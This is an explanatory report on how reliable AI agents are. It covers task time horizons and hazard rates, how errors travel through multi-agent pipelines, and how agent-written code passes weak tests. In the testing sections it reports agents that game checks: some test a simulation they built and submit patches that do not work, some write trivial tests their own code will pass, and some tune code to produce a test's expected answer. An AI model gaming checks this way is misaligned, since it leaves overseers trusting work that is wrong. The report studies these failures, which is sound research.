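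Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts another researcher's analysis that uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose parameter k describes how the hazard changes over time. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the beginning of a task becomes less likely to fail. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Ord was "pretty puzzled" by Opus 4.5, whose k was ordinary despite the wide gap between its two horizons, and he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

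According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, such a curve cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1% per step and the other half 9%. At the first step, 5% of runs fail. By the twentieth, most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, so the surviving runs are mainly on easy tasks, and only 2.3% of them fail at that step. The average hazard has fallen by more than half, although the failure rate of each task has stayed the same. Zhao simulated a mixture of tasks that each had a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit still gave a k of about 0.53. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

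Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, several runs of one task will tend to have the same result. Zhao uses how often two runs of a task both succeed to estimate how much of the curve comes from differences between tasks and how much a changing hazard within tasks could explain.

In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For all five leading models in the older data, the results suggested that the hazard does not fall and may well rise, as one would expect if errors lead to more errors. In the newer data, the same result appeared for three of five leading models when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. It disappeared for all ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

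The method also assumes that a long task is just a longer version of a short one, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Longer tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. An agent that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

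Whether the risk of error rises or falls during a run would affect how companies use agents. If it rises, it makes sense to stop long runs early and restart from a state that somebody has checked. If it falls, the first few steps need the closest attention. To find out, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, and Zhao suggests planting errors along the way.

### What a 50% horizon tells a company

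Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the leading models of the time at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours from that suite are unreliable.

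In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

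The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow.

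Even an exact 50% horizon would do little to help a company decide whether to let an agent work alone. Few companies would accept a process that fails half the time, and the horizon does not show which tasks the agent will fail. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose tasks resemble the first group could rely on the agent far more than the horizon suggests. If its tasks resemble the second group, running the agent again would not help.

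Requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly shortens the tasks it can handle. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. Agents are therefore more consistent on a given task than this simple model implies, both in succeeding and in failing.

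METR's tasks are also more forgiving than much company work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: scoring is automatic, the agent does not deal with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and very few tasks are "punishing". An agent can usually recover from a mistake under these conditions, which raises r. At PocketOS, by contrast, one wrong command from the agent was enough to cause the damage. METR adds that its tasks resemble what a new hire could do without background knowledge, whereas an experienced employee relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company's systems.

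Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of that chart predicted. The internal data and METR's chart cover different kinds of tasks, so METR's measurements may still be correct for its own suite. Results from real work are more relevant to a company deploying agents, and the company's own records would be better still.

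### How long deployed chains are

Most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' study work in short runs. Between July and October 2025, the group surveyed 306 people who build agents, and it focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents in this subset who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene (the paper's abstract has "at most 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a ten-step run would still go wrong 40% of the time and a five-step run 23% of the time.

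The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments. In 16 of these, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so many were closer to what Anthropic's guide calls workflows than to agents. One healthcare system always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. Other systems chain more than 20 subtasks together. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

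These figures come from builders the researchers could reach, largely through Berkeley events and professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey ended in October 2025, and agents can now handle much longer tasks, so some companies may have relaxed their limits. A coding agent with automatic approval can run for far more than ten steps.

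The whole chain of actions can be longer than the number of steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. After a person approves the first ten steps, the agent may take ten more that build on them. Teams told the researchers they deliberately limit the number of steps before an intervention, partly because the agent's plans vary from run to run. Shorter runs give a person more chances to catch an error, but if the person approves a wrong result, the next run starts from it.

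## What happens to an error when one agent hands its work to another?

An agent working alone can recheck a document it has misread, because the document is normally still in its record. When a second agent takes over, it usually receives only what the first one wrote. It then sees a figure stated as fact, without the source document or any sign that the reading was doubtful.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, describes this as a drawback of dividing work, because each agent has to compress its findings into messages. But a hand-off can also help, because a new agent starts without its predecessor's record. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less likely to repeat their mistakes when earlier turns were removed from the record. Much depends on whether the receiving agent has any way to notice that a claim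 is wrong.

### From a wrong figure to an approved report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), follows one wrong figure through four agents. A research agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses this to calculate that costs rose 8.3% on the year before. A writer agent describes the increase as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no access to Boeing's accounts, approves the report after checking only that it is consistent with itself.

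If $71.2 billion was an 8.3% increase, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true costs had fallen by about 4%. The report explains a rise that did not happen, and a manager who asked for a recommendation might get approved advice to renegotiate with suppliers. Correcting only the $71.2 billion would not fix the report, because the percentage, the explanation and the advice all depend on it.

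Singh and Pawar describe an error passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. Each change makes it harder to compare with the source.

### How many planted errors got through

To measure this, they planted 346 wrong figures in the research agent's answers to 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' official filings. They shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40%, more than in the Boeing example, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All four agents ran on the small model GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o then checked each agent's output for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers in it with the correct ones.

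| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by number matching | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the research agent and the analyst, when a figure that anyone could look up became a percentage that had to be recalculated. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both checkers. Some of these may have been left out of the reports altogether, since 300 to 500 words can't cover every figure.

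Stronger models caught more errors at the first stage, the research agent's output. Qwen3.5-397B found 87% of them and Llama 3 70B found only 51%. The models missed more wrong dollar amounts than wrong percentages, because a wrong cost figure for Boeing can look plausible to anyone without the accounts. Singh and Pawar project from the decline they measured that even Qwen would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they did not test it at that stage.

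### Checks at the hand-offs

Another experiment, using Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, compared where to place a check. Without a check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report. A number-matching check after the last agent reduced this to 58.4%. When the same check ran at every hand-off and passed its corrections to the next agent, only 16.2% survived. Of 140 reports, 28 were free of planted errors with the final check, compared with 96 with checks at every hand-off.

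Singh and Pawar's experiment is good evidence that early corrections work, at least where the checker has the correct figures. It does not support their stronger conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The final check could flag an error, but no later agent could correct it, so the result was bound to resemble that of the unchecked pipeline. A company that sent a flagged report back for revision would presumably do better.

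In 87 of the 266 cases that a check caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not put in the right one. The reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for those that had only a final check. A report that uses a false figure throughout can easily score higher on consistency than one with a gap.

The paper also turns these results into a formula that gives an error a fixed chance of escaping the check at each boundary. The chance is 24.6% between raw fact and derived figure, 48.3% between derived figure and narrative, and 89.3% between narrative and invisible error. Each number is 100% minus the share of errors that the check caught. Multiplying the three gives a 10.6% chance of passing every check, much as p^n multiplies the chances of success at each step of a task.

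The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and number formats. But multiplication also assumes that the checks catch errors independently, and in practice they missed many of the same ones. The first check caught 75.4% of errors and all three together caught 76.9%, whereas independent checks with the same rates would have caught 89.4%.

The 89.3% is particularly doubtful. The checks ran in a pipeline that was already removing errors, and only 24.6% of the planted figures were still present at the writer's stage. The margin of error suggests that the last check's 10.7% detection rate is a share of all 346 errors, not of the 85 or so that remained. If so, the check may have caught over 40% of the errors that reached it, and the chance of escape would be nearer 57%. In the earlier experiment, which made no corrections, number matching still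 found 65% of the errors in the writer's text. Errors do become harder to find along the chain, but the paper's data do not show that nine in ten become unrecoverable at the last boundary.

### What a factor of 17.2 means

A chain is only one way to organise agents. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step combines their results. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate their answers. A hybrid team uses both coordination and debate.

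The December 2025 version of the study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in each of the five arrangements on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. A later version added software engineering and command-line tasks, which brought the total to 260. Teams and single agents had matched computing budgets, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

This study's "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, need careful interpretation. The first version of the study defined this factor as the team's failure probability divided by a single agent's, but 17.2 cannot be that ratio. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%. According to the success rates in the same table, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often.

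In the later version, Kim and colleagues call the factor "trace-level" amplification. They calculate it from the tokens in the agents' recorded runs and distinguish it from the ratio of failed tasks. They also apply a single constant for each arrangement to all six sets of tasks, so the factor does not mean that a company would get 17 times as many wrong results.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how the confusion spreads. It derives that when n agents work independently on separate parts and one failure spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. By the same arithmetic as p^n, a team of four agents that each fail 10% of the time would fail 3.4 times as often as one agent. Yet the paper also quotes error-amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4, both above this ceiling, since the teams they come from had only three or four agents.

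Kim and colleagues also measured factual errors, which show the effect of coordination more clearly. Independent teams made 4.6% more of them than single agents, while teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer on average. The coordinator seems to have helped most with preventing lost context. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Hybrid teams made rounding and unit-conversion mistakes more often than single agents, so more communication did not always help.

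### When adding agents helped

Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis by about 81%, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Separate agents could look at revenue, costs and the market at the same time, and a coordinator could combine their findings. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so dividing the work split up information that one agent needed to keep together.

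Effects elsewhere were smaller. Decentralised teams did 9% better at web research and 6% better on office tasks, while independent teams did 35% worse at web research. Across all tasks and arrangements in the first version, teams did 3.5% worse on average, but results varied very widely.

Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was the study's most robust finding, though it rests on six sets of tasks. An earlier, smaller version of the study also found that amplified errors do more damage when agents have many tools, but this result was no longer statistically significant in the larger version. It makes sense for a company to test a single agent first and add others only where the work divides into parts.

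### Receivers correct some errors and create others

The agents in the Boeing example accept what they receive. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a receiver can also correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one.

A receiving agent can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose the sender is wrong 10% of the time and the receiver corrects 40% of those errors, leaving 6%. If the receiver also spoils 5% of the answers that were correct, which make up 90% of the total, it adds another 4.5%. The final error rate is 10.5%, slightly higher than the original 10%. A more reliable sender leaves fewer errors to correct, so the receiver must spoil fewer correct answers to lower the error rate.

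Ganguly and colleagues built a model that estimates an agent's risk of error from a completed run, with separate estimates of how right and wrong senders affect that risk. It rated wrong final answers as riskier than right ones somewhat more reliably than an established baseline, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tracking risk over several steps added 0.03 in sequential chains. These gains are fairly small, and the agents ran on Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those most companies would deploy.

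A chain of agents can reduce errors overall. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The paper's amplification factor, the last score divided by the first, was 0.644. The 17.2 figure is also called an amplification factor but measures something different.

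This seems to contradict the snowball experiment, but the agents in the two studies had very different information. Each agent in the cascade saw the original question and all earlier answers, and could use general knowledge to improve them. The analyst in the snowball pipeline had only the research agent's text and could not know Boeing's costs. Even in the cascade, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which refinement removes unsupported claims but also loses some correct information.

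*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that more capable models are worse at correcting one another. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction, while small models stayed more independent, and suggests that a larger model's persuasive reasoning makes others more likely to defer. If this holds for current models, replacing every agent in a chain with a stronger one could reduce initial mistakes but also make later agents less likely to object to those that remain.

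### Predicting how far an error travels

Before deploying agents, a company would want to know which of its workflows would carry an error furthest. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). The researchers run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A judge model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It does so for several kinds of error, including factual mistakes and invented content.

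For each agent, REPA then estimates how errors from different sources combine in its input and how much of that combined error appears in its output. In a simple chain where one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, REPA predicts that 40% of the original error will remain. The full method uses matrices instead of single percentages, because one kind of error can turn into another and an agent may receive work from several others. After combining these estimates along the route the work takes, REPA needs only the size of the initial error to predict the final one.

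Yu and colleagues tested this on six kinds of workflow with three Qwen models. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, where 1 would mean every case was ranked in the right order. Direct regression, which predicts the final effect from the initial error without looking at the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. REPA can therefore help to compare workflows, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the damage would be.

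In the same experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on where an error entered. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average across the workflows when all agents that read the shared input received the same false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. An outdated company wiki that every agent consults, like the one behind the bad advice at Amazon, could do more damage than a mistake by any single agent, because no other agent would have better information.

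To choose which agent to repair, REPA measures the decline in each agent's work and subtracts the part inherited from earlier agents. It then selects the agent with the largest remaining decline, so an agent whose output is poor only because its input was poor gets a low score. To test this, the researchers disabled the functions of selected agents, then used each repair method to pick one agent to restore to its original instructions. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32.

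They also tried giving retrieved documents only to the agent that REPA selected. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used far more tokens. It was slightly more accurate than the targeted method on one model, clearly more accurate on another and less accurate on the largest. Targeted repair looks efficient, but a company would first have to collect paired runs (about 100 for each agent in the main experiments) and probably repeat them after changing a model.

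### When a judge model counts the wrong thing

REPA's scores come from a judge model, and such models can misclassify a warning about an error as the error itself. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that hallucinations rose by 34% when agents in a team received all of one another's outputs, and took this as evidence that errors were spreading. Rodrigues withdrew that interpretation in a revised version of the paper, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026).

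The June runs had not saved the agents' full outputs, so Rodrigues re-scored a later, unpublished series. In that series, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip, and the booking agent had instructions to use the wrong destination. The original judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge counted that statement as a mistake, even though the planner was pointing out an error.

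Three new judge models, from three companies, classified each mention of a wrong value as either asserted by the agent or attributed to another source. When agents shared all their outputs, the rate of mentions rose by 0.20, but the rate of assertions changed by -0.02 (95% confidence interval -0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs by agents that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

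Errors may still spread. With agents that ran on Llama, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination, and later trials showed a small increase in assertions when a single judge's vote was enough to count one. The agents also had instructions to point out discrepancies, which many company agents may lack. The main result rests on ten trials with full sharing, and no human had yet checked the labels. But the problem affects the comparisons that matter here, because agents that see more of each other's work have more errors to report.

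The results in this section depend on model judges to different degrees. Singh and Pawar measured survival by matching numbers, and Ganguly and colleagues labelled each agent by its final answer, so neither result relies on a model's judgment of the text. But number matching can't easily distinguish a figure that a report relies on from one it disputes. Jamshidi and colleagues combine a judge with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a reference fact, but a sentence with one wrong number may score as very similar to the correct sentence.

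REPA depends most heavily on judges. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less on invented content (0.60). They note that this check does not validate the scores already used for their main prediction results. The judge scores error severity separately, which should help distinguish corrections from new mistakes, but an agent that reports a planted error also produces a different output from one that never saw it. The 0.84 shows that REPA predicts the judge's scores well, but it is less certain how well REPA predicts errors that a person would recognise.

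### How close these pipelines are to company work

The snowball pipeline is structured realistically, since most of the deployments that Pan and colleagues examined also followed a fixed sequence of tasks. Its reviewer sees a polished report but no sources, and so is in much the same position as the reviewer at the online shop.

A company can instead give the reviewer access to the accounts, or pass figures on in a table with a reference to each source, which would probably improve the snowball results. Singh and Pawar expect medical and legal pipelines to have the same weakness, but they tested only financial figures, for which there is one correct answer. Coding agents are different again, because whoever receives a program can often run it.

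Planted errors also differ from the mistakes agents make themselves. A random shift of 30% produces a number that appears nowhere in the company's filings, so a program with access to them can spot it. If an agent accidentally reads last year's column, the wrong number is in the filings, and a check that only looks for it there would accept it.

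## How can code pass its tests and still be wrong?

Running a program shows what it does, but someone still has to decide whether that is right. Software researchers call the difficulty of making this judgment the oracle problem. The right answer is obvious for a function that adds two numbers, but for a discount code that expires at midnight, it depends on what the shop wanted, which may not be in the request.

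A test suite can cover only a sample of possible inputs, so faulty code can pass because no test uses an input that triggers the error. It can also pass because a test uses such an input but accepts the wrong result.

### Missing cases and weak assertions

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch, or code change, for the data-analysis library pandas. The patch mistakenly ignored an option that users can set, but it still passed every original test.

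A test can also miss a fault because it checks the right input too late. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined a known fault in a compression library. The decoder requested memory it should not have needed the first time it handled an empty piece of data, but requested none on later calls. A test that ran the decoder once to warm it up would have missed the fault.

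Sometimes a suitable test exists but nobody runs it. In another of Gao's cases, agents running on two different models made the same change to the testing tool pytest. The change passed the two tests the agents could see but failed others already in the project. Jarmak describes large companies whose tests are too slow to run in full after every change. Such a company might run only the two passing tests and miss the failures.

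Other tests run the faulty code but check too little. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) looked for weak assertions, the lines of a test that state what must be true. They asked agents to write tests for existing software, then replaced the code under test with a version that does nothing. This is a crude form of mutation testing, the practice of planting faults in code to see whether its tests fail.

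In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that handles incoming email in the document manager paperless-ngx. It chose the case where the program has already seen both messages in the mailbox, so the function should return 0, change nothing and leave both messages there. The tests still passed when the researchers replaced the function's whole body with "return 0", because a function that does nothing meets all three conditions. The reference solution used unread messages, which a working function marks as read and the empty one does not.

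Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that the tests that missed the planted fault covered the code thoroughly but had weak assertions. These tests also rarely checked what the software should not do. GPT-5.4 had the best score for writing tests, yet it met all the requirements in only 44% of its attempts. Newer models may do better than those in the May 2026 study, since each Claude Opus release over the previous eight months had improved on the last.

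### Stand-ins that hide the fault

Tests often replace a slow or inconvenient component, such as a payment service, with a mock, which is a stand-in that returns prepared answers or records the calls it receives. Mocks make tests fast, but they can hide a fault in the component they replace. Gao examined a patch for the web framework Django that passed a check using mocks but failed when real database migrations ran.

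Agents sometimes build their own simulation of the software and test that instead of the real software. Gao searched 2,283 patches for such cases and studied five of them closely. All five test scripts passed on the agent's patch, but they also passed on the original, faulty code, so the results couldn't show whether the patch worked. None of the five patches did. Two of the agents submitted their patches after the simulation succeeded.

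In another of the five, the script used a mock to supply the data, and the part of Django that needed the repair never ran. A reviewer who glanced at the script might still have been satisfied, because it did load the real Django.

### A flush from the wrong place

A test can also pass when the right event happens for the wrong reason. Programs often hold text and send it in batches, and calling flush sends it immediately. In Django, calling flush on the wrapper that handles a command's output did nothing, so a message such as "Working..." could appear late. Gao gave this problem to agents running on two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

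The project's own test takes four steps:

1. Write "Working...".
2. Call flush.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check that the underlying output, here a mock, received a flush at some point.

Devstral repaired the flush command, while Qwen left it broken and added a flush to every write. With Qwen's patch, steps 1 and 3 each flushed the output, so step 4 found the expected event even though step 2 still did nothing. The patch also passed the additional official tests that Gao had selected.

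Gao traced each recorded flush to the line that caused it and found that step 2 caused none of them under Qwen's patch. A stricter test cleared the record after the first write and then called flush. Qwen's patch failed this test, and Devstral's passed.

Qwen's patch arguably solved the practical problem, since text now appeared promptly after each write. But it also caused an error when writing to outputs that don't support flushing, which had worked before.

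The test was weak even for correct patches, because it could pass without the call it was supposed to check. When Gao removed step 2, the correct repairs still passed, probably because Python flushes the output when it discards the wrapper at the end, and the mock recorded that flush too.

This example covers only one problem and one wrong patch, so it shows how wrong code can pass a test but not how often that happens. A stronger model might have written a better patch, but Qwen's patch would have passed the test no matter who wrote it.

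### Tests that share the author's misunderstanding

More tests by the same agent would probably not have exposed the online shop's time-zone mistake, because they would have used London time too. Such a test can have a strict assertion and use real components, and still pass when the code behaves wrongly.

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tests agents wrote for a program that already contained the official fix with the tests they wrote for their own code when they did the whole job. A judge model read Claude Sonnet 4.6's tests and rated them 91 out of 100 when the fix was provided and 69 when the agent did the whole job.

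Guan and colleagues say that models often wrote trivial tests that their own code would pass, in order to finish quickly, but this motive is a guess. Agents in the first situation could also look at a correct program while writing their tests, whereas those in the second had only their own code, which might be wrong. An agent that uses its own code as a guide to correct behaviour will write tests that agree with that code, even if it isn't trying to finish quickly.

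### What a pass proves

Tests that accept some wrong patches can still be useful. How much a pass proves depends on the tests and on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, a the chance that the tests accept a correct patch, and w the chance that they accept a wrong one. The share of passing patches that are wrong is then

(1 - c)w / [(1 - c)w + ca].

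Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and that 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones pass the tests. Out of 1,000 patches, 665 of the 700 correct ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the patches that pass are wrong. If only 20% of the patches are correct, 190 correct patches and 240 wrong ones pass the same tests, so 56% of those that pass are wrong.

In both cases, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by a/w, here about 3.2. Odds of 7 to 3 rise to more than 7 to 1, but odds of 1 to 4 rise only to slightly worse than even. If a company moves an agent from routine fixes to harder work and keeps the same tests, it should trust each pass less.

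Improving tests so that they reject more wrong patches helps far more than improving them so that they pass more correct ones. If 20% of patches are correct, and the tests pass 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, then 56% of the patches that pass are wrong. Lowering the pass rate for wrong patches to 5% cuts that share to 17%, while raising the pass rate for correct patches to 100% cuts it only to 55%.

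### What happens when an agent retries until the tests pass

When an agent keeps editing until its tests pass, each attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. For the same tests as before, the table shows the share of all tasks that end in a false pass when the agent stops at its first pass, assuming the result of each attempt is independent of the others.

| Agent | 1 attempt | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | No limit |
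|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is correct 70% of the time | 9% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Each attempt is correct 20% of the time | 24% | 45% | 52% | 56% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never the other 30% | 9% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

With a single attempt, the weaker agent in the second row fails the tests on 57% of tasks. Without a limit on attempts, these failures disappear, but more than half of all tasks end in a false pass. A manager who looked only at the test pass rate would see it rise from 43% to 100%.

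The third row is probably closer to real work, because agents tend to be consistent on a given task, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. When an agent cannot solve a task, each attempt produces a wrong patch that has a 30% chance of passing the tests, so after five attempts 83% of such tasks have a wrong patch that passes. In this example, a patch that first passes on the third attempt is wrong 96% of the time.

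Real attempts are not independent. An agent that submits the same mistake twice will normally get the same result twice, which makes the table too pessimistic. Failure messages can help the agent find the real fault, which raises c. They can also reveal the exact answer the test checks for, which raises w if the agent then adjusts its code just to produce that answer.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

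Most measurements come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source projects, or from similar benchmarks. An agent receives the report and the code and writes a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes tests that the agent never sees, which come from the change that originally fixed the problem. The benchmark's makers check that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, known as the reference fix. This check does not show that the tests reject every wrong patch or accept every other correct one.

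In 2024, the study SWE-bench+ manually checked a GPT-4 agent's successful patches and found that 31.1% were suspicious because the tests were inadequate. For another 32.7%, the problem report or its comments revealed the solution. Excluding both groups reduced the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. In 2025, UTBoost used a language model to write additional tests and found 345 patches that two versions of the SWE-bench benchmark had wrongly marked as passing. Both sets of figures come from the summary in Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*.

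The problem persists with later benchmarks and agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for OpenAI. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for these tasks, and that the new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best submissions.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Of 1,854 passing patches, they classed 26.1% as wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. They classed a patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script then showed that it had broken something that worked both in the old code and with the reference fix. This rule misses patches that break nothing but only partly fix the problem.

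The 26.1% could be too high or too low. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches classed as wrong, and one agreed with the verdict in 10 cases and the other in 12. If those rates held for the whole set, the confirmed share would be between 17% and 21%. The patches also came from a model with only 9 billion parameters. A stronger agent would write more correct patches, so by the formula, fewer of its passing patches should be wrong.

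People wrote the tests in all these studies, but companies increasingly let agents write tests too. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well that works. Its October benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches from coding agents. According to the official tests, 27,749 of the patches are correct and 54,830 are wrong. For each task, an agent reads a problem report and writes a test suite, which the researchers run on every patch for that task.

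| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistake | Wrong among passes if 70% are correct | Wrong among passes if 20% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 50% | 9.2% | 9% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 62% | 7.9% | 10% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% | 7.1% | 8% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 41% | 6.0% | 17% | 66% |

The last two columns apply the formula to the benchmark's average rates. They are upper estimates because they count a run with no clear verdict as one in which the tests accepted the wrong patch. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any other model's, but passing Claude Opus 5's tests would be slightly stronger evidence that a patch is correct, because Opus 5's tests accepted many more correct patches.

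A task counts as free of mistakes only if the tests fail on the old code, pass with the reference fix and correctly classify every patch, about 133 per task on average. This standard is very strict, and Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks that most agents found easy, so the 9.2% doesn't mean that agents' tests are useless on the remaining tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the usual standard, failing on the old code and passing with the reference fix, on 59% of tasks. However, that standard is evidently much too weak to show whether a test suite can correctly classify other patches.

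Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to incomplete problem reports. One task concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, and so accepted a patch that counts as wrong. They also required an error message when the list was empty and so rejected a patch that counts as correct. The problem report mentions neither the order nor the empty list. The official tests define the correct behavior for the benchmark, but a company with only the report would have to ask someone what the software should do in these cases.

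### Tests that reject correct work

A test can require behavior that nobody asked for. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django problem in which a date field crashed if someone entered an enormous year. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to be fixed. The official test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0" for such a date, so a patch that prevents the crash but returns what the user typed fails the test.

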